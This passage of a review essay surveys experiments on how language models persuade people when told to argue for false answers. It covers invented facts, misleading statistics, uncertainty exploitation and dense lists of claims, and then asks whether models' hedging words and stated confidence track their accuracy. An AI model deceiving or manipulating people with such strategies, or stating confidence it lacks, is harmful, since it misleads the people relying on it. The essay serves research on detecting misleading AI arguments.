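That can't be the whole explanation, because persuaders did best when they argued for true answers that they had initially rejected. They may have found good reasons for the true answer once they had to look for them, and changed their minds. Persuaders told to defend a falsehood would have found fewer good reasons. Another possibility is that some questions were easier than others. A persuader who argued against his first answer had started out agreeing with the listener. If the assigned answer was false, both had been right at first, probably because the question was easy. The four rates are rough because there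 were only 122 of these conversations.

### What people noticed without being told

In Experiment 1, participants learned the correct answer after each of five conversations. The model persuaded them in the last conversation 95% of the time if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had never been right. In Experiment 2, participants did not get this feedback, and the corresponding rates were 90%, 88% and 89%, so four misleading conversations had no effect on how persuasive the model was in the fifth.

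Experiment 3 repeated this with 420 people, using a last question that each person had already answered correctly and with great confidence. The model argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, a model that had always been right until then persuaded people 67% of the time, while one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

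Jones and colleagues had predicted that people would partly detect the bad advisor without feedback, because a model might, for example, contradict itself, use a different rhetorical style or apply more pressure when it was wrong. In Experiment 2, people did estimate that the consistently wrong model made incorrect statements more often than the consistently right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they kept taking the wrong model's advice.

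In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people did become warier without feedback. Compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while compliance with its right answers did not clearly fall. After quiz takers had resisted one of Claude's falsehoods and stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. People who catch falsehoods probably know more, so they might have complied less anyway. But compliance with human persuaders hardly changed after the same experience (59.1% against 60.0%), so knowledge alone doesn't explain the difference. The quiz was also easier, which gave people more chances to notice a persuader's falsehoods.

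### What the false arguments contained

Jones and colleagues also compared the contents of true and false arguments. They developed 14 categories from sample transcripts and used GPT-5.5 to label 3,563 conversations. Its labels matched those of two human coders about as well as the coders matched each other.

Models used mathematics and general principles, such as scientific laws, more often when they argued for true answers. When they argued for false ones, they more often acknowledged the listener's view before disagreeing, with phrases like "I get why you'd think that, but..." The study reports these differences as odds ratios. Since the models argued for true and false answers about equally often, readers can estimate how often each strategy appeared in true and false arguments from its odds ratio and overall frequency.

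| What the model did | Estimated rate for false answers | Estimated rate for true answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used mathematics | 33% | 57% | 0.6 |
| Appealed to a general principle | 26% | 36% | 0.7 |
| Acknowledged the listener's view | 63% | 51% | 1.25 |

If a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is arguing for a falsehood, acknowledgement should raise her estimate to about 12%, and mathematics should lower it to about 6%. Mathematics is the stronger cue, but it is more a matter of content than of style. A probability puzzle has a calculation that leads to the right answer, and a model defending the wrong one has to omit that calculation or make a mistake in it. The cue would be of little use on topics that don't involve calculation.

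Models that praised the listener's intelligence or reasoning succeeded more often, particularly if they did so in their first message, when the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high. But flattery isn't among the strategies that Jones and colleagues found more often on one side than the other. Acknowledgement, by contrast, was slightly more common in false arguments and was associated with failure. Neither result shows what caused the listener's decision, because a model may flatter someone who already seems to be agreeing and acknowledge the objections of someone who doesn't. GPT-5 also flattered much less than GPT-4.5, in 8% of conversations compared with 40% on the same questions, so a cue learned from one model may be rare in the next.

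False statements were a far stronger cue than any of these, for readers who could recognise them. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 made false statements in 96% of the conversations where it argued for a false answer and 4.8% of those where it argued for a true one, a likelihood ratio of 20. For human persuaders the figures were 88% and 35%, a ratio of only 2.5, because people often supported true answers with nonsense, such as the claim that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". A false detail is much weaker evidence of a wrong conclusion when it comes from a human than when it comes from GPT-5. Only 1.4% of all conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones, perhaps because the instructions gave the models no reason to avoid lying.

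Jones and colleagues' 14 categories don't cover expressed confidence, hedging or emotion, and neither do the narrower labels they combined to make them. They started with 50 candidate strategies and dropped those on which coders agreed poorly. Their appendix doesn't list all 50, so the dropped strategies could have included emotion or confidence. They have released the transcripts, so someone could count hedges and words of certainty on each side. Until then, the study gives no direct evidence on whether a confident or emotional style is a sign of a false argument.

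### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared false arguments with. If most people start out nearer the truth than falsehood, true arguments will look strong when researchers count final answers, because many people would have answered correctly anyway. Those people also have less room to improve, so true arguments will look weak if researchers measure how far beliefs move. The same starting point could therefore produce both the 43-point gap in Liu and colleagues' quiz and the greater effect of deceptive explanations in Danry and colleagues' study.

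Listeners' prior knowledge probably explains more of the variation in results than the choice of measure does. Using the same kinds of questions and the same models, Jones and colleagues found that true arguments had almost no advantage over false ones when listeners were unsure, but a substantial advantage when listeners were confident. When an experiment includes both people who know the answer and people who are guessing, its result will depend on the proportion of each.

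The topic can also affect whether true arguments have an advantage, because listeners can check some claims in their heads but find the reasons for others hard to accept. One question in Jones and colleagues' experiments was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, and fills its jar on day 10, would half fill it. The answer is day 9, and models told to argue for day 5 gave up in 54% of conversations. But when the question was whether 0.999..., with the nines repeating forever, equals 1, persuaders did better arguing for the false answer than for the true one.

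It is less clear how much conversation matters. Durmus and colleagues and Danry and colleagues gave people a single message, while the other two studies let them reply. In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues also gave some people a hint that stated an answer without reasons. In the first four trials without feedback, true hints succeeded 25% of the time and false ones 32%, compared with 81% and 48% in conversations, so the true answers can't simply have been more plausible at first sight. However, in the first conversations of that group, the rates were 65% for true answers and 59% for false ones, too close to tell apart.

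A bare hint also contains no argument, so this comparison can't show how a full written argument would have done. None of the four studies tested the same claims both in conversation and in a single written argument. Prior knowledge and the chance to ask questions were associated with a truth advantage in these experiments, and someone who knows little about bridges and reads one letter about Mill Road has neither.

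## Whether wording or the number of claims does the persuading

An editor worried about the vivid letter on the Mill Road bridge could refuse to print phrases like "hear the rivets scream", and an AI developer could similarly train a model to avoid emotional language. Such a rule would protect readers only if vivid wording were a large part of what persuades them. Otherwise, a misleading letter with 25 plain sentences about load limits and inspection dates would comply with the rule and might persuade more people than the vivid letter.

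Recent experiments suggest that language models persuade mainly by making many factual claims. Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation.

### Eight instructions for persuading

The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. In its three experiments, 76,977 participants in the UK rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Most then chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which argued for a stance the researchers had chosen. Afterwards, participants rated the statements again, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

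In each conversation, the model followed one of eight randomly chosen instructions. Six called for a single strategy: presenting plenty of facts and evidence, telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values (moral reframing), drawing out the listener's views before arguing (deep canvassing), showing that other people agreed, or arguing as in a parliamentary debate. The seventh described all six strategies and let the model choose, and the eighth was only to be as persuasive as possible. The storytelling instruction comes closest to a test of vividness.

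The information instruction worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. The runner-up beat the basic instruction by only 1.4 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

GPT-4o then extracted 466,769 checkable claims from more than 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Instructions that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by an average of 0.30 points per extra claim (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation, which measures how closely the instructions follow this trend, was 0.76, but its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. With only eight instructions to compare, claim density might account for almost all of the differences between them or almost none. In a separate analysis of every condition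 in the experiments, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion.

The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so we can be confident that the information instruction caused the extra persuasion. It is less certain that the claims themselves did, because a model told to use facts may also sound more serious or answer objections more directly.

A 200-word message, which allows no reply, like a letter to a newspaper, still persuaded participants, but conversations were 41% more persuasive for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. Conversations also have room for more claims, so this difference doesn't isolate the effect of being able to reply.

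### More claims, and more false ones

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the fact-checkers. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims did. But many of the changes that made models more persuasive made them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
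|---|---|---|
| Information instruction, GPT-4o (March 2025) | Higher | 78% to 62% |
| Information instruction, GPT-4.5 (second experiment) | Higher | 70% to 56% |
| Information instruction, GPT-4.5 (third experiment) | Higher | 82% to 72% |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Llama models with replies picked by a persuasion predictor | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
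| Llama models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | No clear change | +4.9 points |

The persuasion predictor was a second model that scored at least 12 possible replies at each turn and chose the one most likely to change the listener's mind. The researchers also used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasion. These averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conversations. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one overall.

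More persuasive models aren't always less accurate. Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy therefore seems to depend on how developers train and instruct a model, which readers usually don't know.

### Whether the false claims do the work

Accuracy may have fallen because false claims are more persuasive than true ones, or as a by-product of asking for many claims, since a model told to produce 25 facts runs out of accurate ones.

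To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told one large Llama model to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information instruction, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, while persuasion fell by 0.7 points, a drop that could easily be chance (p = .157). Across all the conditions, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. They therefore lean towards the by-product explanation.

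The test rules out a large benefit from telling this model to fabricate when it is already making many factual claims. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about −1.7 to +0.3 points, so the gain was probably no more than 0.3 points. But the instruction changed the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or half a claim in a conversation with 20. If replacing a true claim with a false one added 0.5 points, which is more than the average for a whole extra claim, the expected gain would be only 0.25 points, too small for the experiment to detect.

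The result also suggests another explanation for why Durmus and colleagues' models persuaded people most when allowed to invent facts. The same prompt invited the models to supply statistics and sources, so those arguments may have contained more claims.

Predicting which arguments contain errors doesn't require knowing which explanation is right. If arguments that make many claims are reliably less accurate, the number of claims helps predict errors even if the errors don't make the arguments more persuasive.

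### A model slowed to human speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against skilled people. The strongest of these people were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for bonuses, but the models still moved opinion further than they did. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching, the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

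The models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. The researchers therefore added a condition in which the AI had to match the debaters' length and speed. Models don't reliably obey word limits, so the researchers reset the limit each day with the formula

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the data already collected. If the target is 51 words and a model has averaged 61 halfway through, its new limit is (51 − 30.5)/0.5, or 41 words.

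At human length and speed, the AI's estimated advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

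Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion (R² = 0.89). The average number of accurate claims explained 75%. If false claims did not persuade readers, the number of accurate claims should predict persuasion better than the total, so the comparison suggests that readers responded to false claims too. But the comparison uses only 13 averages, and the two counts usually rise and fall together.

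Persuasion seems to depend on the total number of claims rather than their density. The constrained AI persuaded less than the unconstrained AI, even though it made roughly one claim for every 30 words, compared with one for every 50.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation either. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made about 4.6 afterwards. The constrained AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. If going from 12 claims to 37 adds 4.2 points, and equal proportional increases have equal effects, then going from 4.6 to 12 should add about 3.6. Either the debaters compensated for making fewer claims in some other way, or the limits on length and speed hurt the AI for reasons besides the lost claims.

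Confident wording doesn't explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer intensifying words and fewer hedges than people did, and adjusting for both did not reduce its lead. But in the quiz where Claude argued for right and wrong answers, absolute words accounted for a small part of its lead over humans. In most conversations with a human persuader, the persuader reported relying more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

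Hackenburg and colleagues list three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may persuade people a little further, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular listener, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the third reason is right, a long list of facts works much as a confident tone is supposed to, by giving an impression of knowledge to someone who hasn't weighed the reasons.

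### Invented facts and emotional appeals in writing

Evidence from single written arguments is closer to the bridge letters. Yeo, Jin and colleagues (*Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, 2026) sorted thousands of arguments written by language models into eight deceptive strategies. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 write new arguments of 250 to 300 words, each using one strategy, on topics such as lab-grown meat and drone registration. For comparison, it wrote some arguments using only facts and others combining three strategies.

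Each of 602 participants read ten arguments of one type, half of them opposing the participant's existing view. The researchers counted an argument as successful if it moved the participant's rating on a seven-point scale by any amount in the intended direction. Four strategies succeeded significantly more often when they opposed the participant's view than when they supported it.

| Strategy | How it works | Success against the reader's view |
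|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Invents facts or selects them misleadingly | 69.7% |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Keeps the claim vague and asks opponents to disprove it | 57.3% |
| Authority misuse | Invents or distorts expert support | 39.7% |
| Topic manipulation | Attacks opponents or a distorted version of their case | 39.0% |

The other four were emotional manipulation, appeals to social norms, slanted framing and logical fallacies. When arguments opposed the reader's view, only information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation changed opinions significantly more than the factual arguments did. Combining emotional manipulation and slanted framing with information manipulation was no more persuasive than the strongest single strategy. With only about 60 people in each group, the study could have been too small to detect a modest effect of emotion, but its results are no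 reason to treat emotional wording as the main danger.

In Yeo and colleagues' experiment, invented or misleadingly selected facts persuaded more than true ones, unlike in the test with the Llama model. This may be because they compared arguments designed to distort information with arguments meant to be entirely factual, whereas the Llama model already made some false claims under the ordinary instruction. The false arguments may also have contained more statistics, or more striking ones, so this experiment can't show whether falsehood itself persuades. Each strategy had only one argument for each side of each topic, all written by the same model, so a few unusually good arguments could have affected the ranking.

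Interviews with ten people who thought aloud as they read suggest why a fact can persuade readers who doubt it. One thought a statistic was absurdly high but found the situation plausible without it. Another, who strongly opposed a ban on petrol cars, doubted the figures for cleaner air but still moved to a neutral position. Both seem to have discounted the numbers but accepted the causal story the numbers were meant to support.

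### The same facts in grander prose

None of these studies changed the wording while keeping the facts the same. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, came closer. They showed 320 people facts about a student or a worker, along with GPT-4o's prediction of whether the student would pass a class or the worker earned above a certain amount. Some people saw no explanation of the prediction, and others saw one written neutrally, persuasively, or in the style of propaganda with logical fallacies. The three versions drew on the same facts and were similar in length.

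The propaganda was vivid, with one explanation describing a woman "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". But the propaganda didn't make people follow the AI more often than the neutral explanations did. Only the neutral explanations produced a statistically significant increase in reliance compared with showing the AI's prediction alone, and the researchers suggest that people may have found the propaganda unconvincing.

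The explanations did not make people's decisions more accurate. An exploratory analysis by Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance on the AI occurred on questions it got wrong. The explanations supported the model's own prediction, so they could mislead without being deceptive. A plainly worded account of the student's study hours could mislead people just as a flowery one could.

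This is fairly good evidence that grand wording adds little when readers can see the facts. It is weaker evidence about ordinary vivid writing, since a style that imitates propaganda may put people off. Participants also learned the right answer after every decision, which newspaper readers seldom do.

### Responding to evidence they can't check

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford (2025) argues that the political experiments are good news for human rationality, because the models persuaded as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, rather than through special wording. Psychological techniques and messages tailored to the individual mattered less than facts, and most of the facts were accurate.

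The follow-up results give this reading some support. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but the human persuaders' effect had shrunk by at least as large a proportion. If long, rapid messages had worked mainly by leaving people no time to think, we might have expected the AI's effect to fade faster than the humans' did.

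People didn't seem to notice when the evidence was false. In the same experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A reader persuaded by 25 statistics is responding to evidence in one sense, but she would have responded in much the same way if several had been false.

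True facts can also mislead when an advocate selects them. The models in the political experiments argued for stances the researchers assigned, so the number of facts they produced depended on their instructions and abilities as well as on the merits of the case. A model that can find 20 true facts for closing the bridge can perhaps find 20 for keeping it open, so someone who reads only one list has little reason to be persuaded by its length.

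Stafford acknowledges that competing sides might invent facts when they can't find them, but expects people to stop trusting models that spread lies. People can do that only if they find out about the lies, and in Jones and colleagues' experiments, a misleading model lost influence only when participants learned the right answers.

### Claim density as a warning sign

Claim density is a better guide than vividness to which AI arguments will persuade. For at least some models, it is also a better guide to where a model's false claims will be. When GPT-4o followed the information instruction, the share of its claims that were false rose from 22% to 38%. But the political issues had no agreed right answers, so these figures can't show how often claim-heavy arguments lead to a false conclusion.

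A long argument will nearly always contain a false claim, even if its author is no less accurate than others. If 19% of claims are false, as in the political experiments overall, and errors are independent, an argument with five claims has a 65% chance of containing at least one error, and an argument with 25 claims has a chance of over 99%. A single mistake in a long argument by a model with this error rate is therefore weak evidence against the argument's conclusion.

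Suppose 10% of the arguments a reader meets are misleading. An argument dense with claims would be more likely misleading than honest only if dense arguments were more than nine times as common among misleading arguments as among honest ones. Even if 90% of misleading arguments were dense, fewer than 10% of honest ones could be dense for this to hold. If 40% of honest arguments were dense, the likelihood ratio would be 2.25, and a dense argument would have a 20% chance of being misleading. The same ratio would be more useful to someone sorting campaign messages if half of them were misleading, since it would raise the probability from 50% to 69%.

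No experiment has measured these rates, and they probably differ between people and language models. Human liars tend to give less detail than truth-tellers, and an honest engineer's report on a bridge may contain more checkable claims than anything else written about it, so the ratio could well be below 1 for human writers. It might be above 1 for models told to win an argument with facts, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. A reader who doesn't know who or what wrote a letter can't tell which ratio to use.

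A rule that penalised dense arguments would therefore remove many of the most informative letters along with the misleading ones. It makes more sense to treat a long list of claims as a reason to check the few that the conclusion depends on. Checking those claims would still do little against uncertainty exploitation, the second most effective strategy in Yeo and colleagues' experiment. A writer can use this strategy without vivid wording or checkable facts, for example by asking whether the council can prove the bridge won't fail.

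## Whether a language model's words of certainty track its accuracy

In the persuasion experiments, models argued for positions that researchers had assigned. A model can also mislead people by answering an ordinary question incorrectly. If models wrote "almost certainly" mostly before right answers and "I think" mostly before wrong ones, readers could use the wording to spot these errors.

Suppose a reader asks a model when the Mill Road bridge opened. It replies that the bridge "almost certainly" opened in 1931, which she takes to mean a probability of about 95%. She asks ten more times, and nine of the replies also give 1931, but the bridge opened in 1934. The wording and her interpretation of it both fitted the model's internal confidence, which researchers often estimate from agreement between repeated answers. It still didn't show whether the answer was accurate, because a model that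 has learned a common mistake can repeat it consistently.

Conversely, a model might write "perhaps" mainly before correct answers, and readers would then doubt those answers. So it matters whether a study compares a model's wording with its accuracy, its internal confidence or how readers interpret the wording.

### What "fairly certain" is worth

Epistemic markers are words and phrases that express certainty or doubt. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, asked whether markers could be informative even if models use them differently from people. They define a marker's confidence as the share of answers containing it that are correct. If a model is right in 82 of the 100 answers where it writes "fairly certain", the phrase has a confidence of 82% for that model on those questions, whatever people normally mean by it.

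Now suppose, using invented numbers, that answers with "fairly certain" are right 82% of the time on trivia but 61% of the time on law. Someone who learned the phrase's value from trivia would overestimate the model's accuracy on law by 21 points, because the phrase doesn't correspond to a fixed probability of being right. It could still be a consistent sign of better accuracy. If the model is right on 75% of all the trivia questions and 50% of all the legal ones, then in both subjects the odds of an error are about 0.65 times as high for answers with the phrase as for all answers. But to estimate the accuracy of an answer from that ratio, the reader would need to know how well the model does on each subject.

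Liu, Zong and colleagues tested seven models on seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, maths, medicine and law. They told each model to include one marker in every answer. They then measured how often answers with each marker were correct in one set, and used that rate to predict how often answers with the same marker would be correct in another. Separately, they asked the models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100.

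The researchers scored these predictions using expected calibration error. They grouped answers by their predicted chance of being right, measured the gap between prediction and actual accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

| Model | Marker's record from the same dataset | Marker's record from a different dataset | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.8 points | 10.4 points | 8.9 points |
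| GPT-4o | 8.6 points | 11.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 10.6 points | 24.8 points | 24.5 points |
| Average of all seven | 8.2 points | 17.7 points | 16.6 points |

The average error more than doubled when the record came from a different dataset. Within a dataset, markers did better than stated numbers for every model except GPT-4o. But this comparison favours the markers, because the researchers took the stated numbers at face value. If a model is right 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%, someone with a record of its answers can correct for that too. The results show that a record from the same kind of question is valuable, but they don't show that words are better than numbers.

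The markers' relative accuracy also varied between datasets, unlike that of the stable cue in the invented example. When the researchers ranked markers by accuracy, the average correlation between the rankings on different datasets was only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time. Some of this variation could be chance, since the researchers included markers with as few as ten uses, which leaves a margin of error of about 23 points. But the correlation was still 0.21 when they required 100 uses.

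They also criticise the models because hardly any markers went with very low accuracy. This criticism seems unfair for the three datasets with yes/no questions, because a model that expected to be wrong 90% of the time could give the other answer.

### Whether markers reflect internal confidence

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) compared uncertainty markers with models' internal confidence instead of their accuracy. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. To measure a model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and had another model judge whether each answer contradicted the sentence. If two out of ten answers contradict it, the confidence is 0.8. A marker's value is the average confidence of the sentences that contain it.

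These values also transferred poorly between tasks. Averaged over the 13 models, the error in predicting a sentence's internal confidence from its marker was about 0.12 within a dataset and 0.20 across datasets.

Unlike Liu, Zong and colleagues, Liu and Cohan found that most models kept their markers in roughly the same order across tasks. The rank correlation was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. Much of this consistency came from sentences with no hedge, which the researchers treated as a separate marker. When they left those sentences out, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B.

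The prompts may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Liu and Cohan asked the model to use a marker only when it was uncertain, so the absence of a marker was informative, whereas Liu, Zong and colleagues asked for one every time. Whether a model hedges at all seems to be the most consistent signal of accuracy, with its choice between "probably" and "I think" adding much less.

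A low error can also be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error across datasets, 0.12, but the internal confidence of its markers typically varied by only 8% of the average, so it made little difference which marker it used.

Internal confidence is still some guide to accuracy. Liu and Cohan plot results by correctness for two models, and in both, markers in right answers tended to have higher internal confidence than markers in wrong ones.

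The gap between a model's internal confidence and how decisive people would find a marker was larger for markers with high internal confidence in the two models plotted for this comparison. The researchers measured the size of the gap but not its direction, so the plots can't show whether readers would trust such sentences too much or too little. Readers also respond to features other than markers, such as the length of an explanation.

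Liu and Cohan told four models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty, a prompt that earlier research had found made models' wording better match how people interpret it. In this test, the prompt made each model's internal confidence vary less from one confidence marker to another. Wording can therefore become more natural to readers without better distinguishing the answers a model is confident in from those it is unsure of.

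### Hedging and abandoned answers

A model's wording might instead show how easily it would abandon its answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer 2,052 multiple-choice questions. When a model answered correctly, the researchers showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. In the main test, the same model had written the argument in a separate session. The most stable model, Qwen3.5-35B, abandoned 17.5% of its right answers, and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3%.

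The answers that models later abandoned were longer and contained more hedging than those they kept. The researchers didn't report whether models were more likely to keep first answers that contained more words of certainty. They did count those words in the wrong arguments made against the answers, and found more of them in arguments that failed to persuade the model. The prompt had banned hedging in these arguments, though, so this compares assertive arguments with even more assertive ones.

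Nikeghbal and colleagues warn that these are correlates, not causes. Their word lists are also crude. "But" and "however" count as hedges, although they often introduce a contrast without expressing doubt. The software searched for strings of letters, so it would count the "but" in "distribution" as a hedge. The list of confident words includes "therefore", "thus" and "hence", which are common in mathematical reasoning.

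Differences in topic could explain both findings. Models abandoned about 81% of their right answers on moral disputes but 21% on elementary mathematics. Answers about ethics may contain more hedges, and "therefore" may appear more often in arguments about mathematics.

The experiment gives better evidence about a different kind of wording. When the researchers added a note saying that the model had written the opposing argument itself, the model abandoned its answer more often, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. The questions and arguments were the same with and without the note, so topic can't explain the difference.

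None of these results show whether hedging is a sign of error, because the researchers challenged only right answers. Even when a model hedged an answer and then abandoned it under challenge, its original answer was right.

### Stated odds

Stating confidence as a percentage avoids the vagueness of phrases like "fairly certain", but a model's percentages can still be inaccurate. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. The models stated an average confidence of 88% in answers that were right 79% of the time. They were too confident on hard tests and not confident enough on some easy ones.

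To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues asked models to predict the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached, and to state the probability that the prediction would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probabilities came from life tables. For predictions within one year, the stated probability averaged 34%, but the real probability was about 10%.

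Models marketed as reasoning models did much better on this test. Over all four ranges, their average confidence was 53.5% and their average chance of being right was 54.2%. For the other models, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%. But life expectancy is an unusually clear case, since a wider range is obviously easier to hit. The difficulty of a legal question may be much less obvious.

Answers that a language model states with 90% confidence may be right more often than that on an easy test and less often on a hard one. The percentage then has much the same defect as "fairly certain", because the accuracy it corresponds to depends on how hard the questions are.

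ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 four-choice questions, using the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random and always says 25% scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103, but five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of the newer Google models.

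Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score shows that the numbers it stated helped separate right answers from wrong ones. It was right 82.7% of the time, and stating that figure for every answer would have scored 0.827 × 0.173, or 0.143, the best possible score for a fixed number. Its actual score was better, though part of the improvement may have come from recognising one type of question. A quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, and models tended to state 25% for these.

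Some strong models are better calibrated on their most confident answers than they are overall. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that, in a test on filling gaps in proofs, the overall calibration error was 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. Among the answers each model was most confident in, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini.

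The evidence about newer models is weaker. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. When only the relevant documents were available, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5%, but 83% were right. Confidence scores this uniformly high are little help in identifying the wrong answers.

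Fable 5's stated confidence was more informative. With irrelevant documents mixed in, 89% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were correct, compared with 65% of those it gave with confidence in the 80s, though the latter group had only 26 answers. The grading software also rejected some correct answers because of their format, so both models may be better calibrated than these results suggest.

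### Training a model to state its odds

More capable models aren't automatically better calibrated. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the best-calibrated models on the proof test, although only 41% of its answers were right. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* concludes that good calibration very likely requires training or design changes aimed at it. Ordinary training can also make calibration worse; ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback distorts models' internal probability estimates.

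A reward for right answers alone gives a model no reason to say 60% instead of 99%. A penalty based on the Brier score does. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model states p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so the penalty is lowest when p equals q. Exaggeration and excessive caution both increase the penalty.

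A model can be well calibrated even if its stated confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can have a calibration error of zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Suppose two models each get 80 out of 100 questions right. One gives 80% confidence every time. The other gives 98% for 50 answers, of which 49 are right, and 62% for the other 50, of which 31 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps a reader decide which answers to check. The Brier score, where lower is better, distinguishes them, with 0.16 for the first and about 0.13 for the second.

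A penalty on stated numbers also doesn't train the rest of the model's wording. A model could learn to report 62% when asked for a number and still write "definitely" when nobody asks. To train the words as well, developers would have to assign a probability to each phrase, based either on how often the model has been right when using it or on what readers take it to mean.

### When to rely on the words

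Suppose an editor regularly asks one model about local history and checks 200 of its answers. It hedged 50 of them, of which 30 were right, and didn't hedge the other 150, of which 135 were right. The next time it hedges on such a question, she should put the chance of an error at about 40%, compared with 10% if it doesn't hedge. The likelihood ratio for hedging is about 3.1, much higher than for most of the cues researchers have found in human lies. (These numbers are also invented, and with 50 hedged answers the 40% could be off by 14 points either way.)

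The editor needs a new record if she switches models or starts asking about a different kind of question, such as structural engineering. Liu, Zong and colleagues found smaller errors on sets of questions about a single subject, such as medicine (6.3 points), than on the broad test MMLU (16.0 points), even when the marker's record came from the same dataset. Her old record might also fail if someone tells the model to sound more authoritative.

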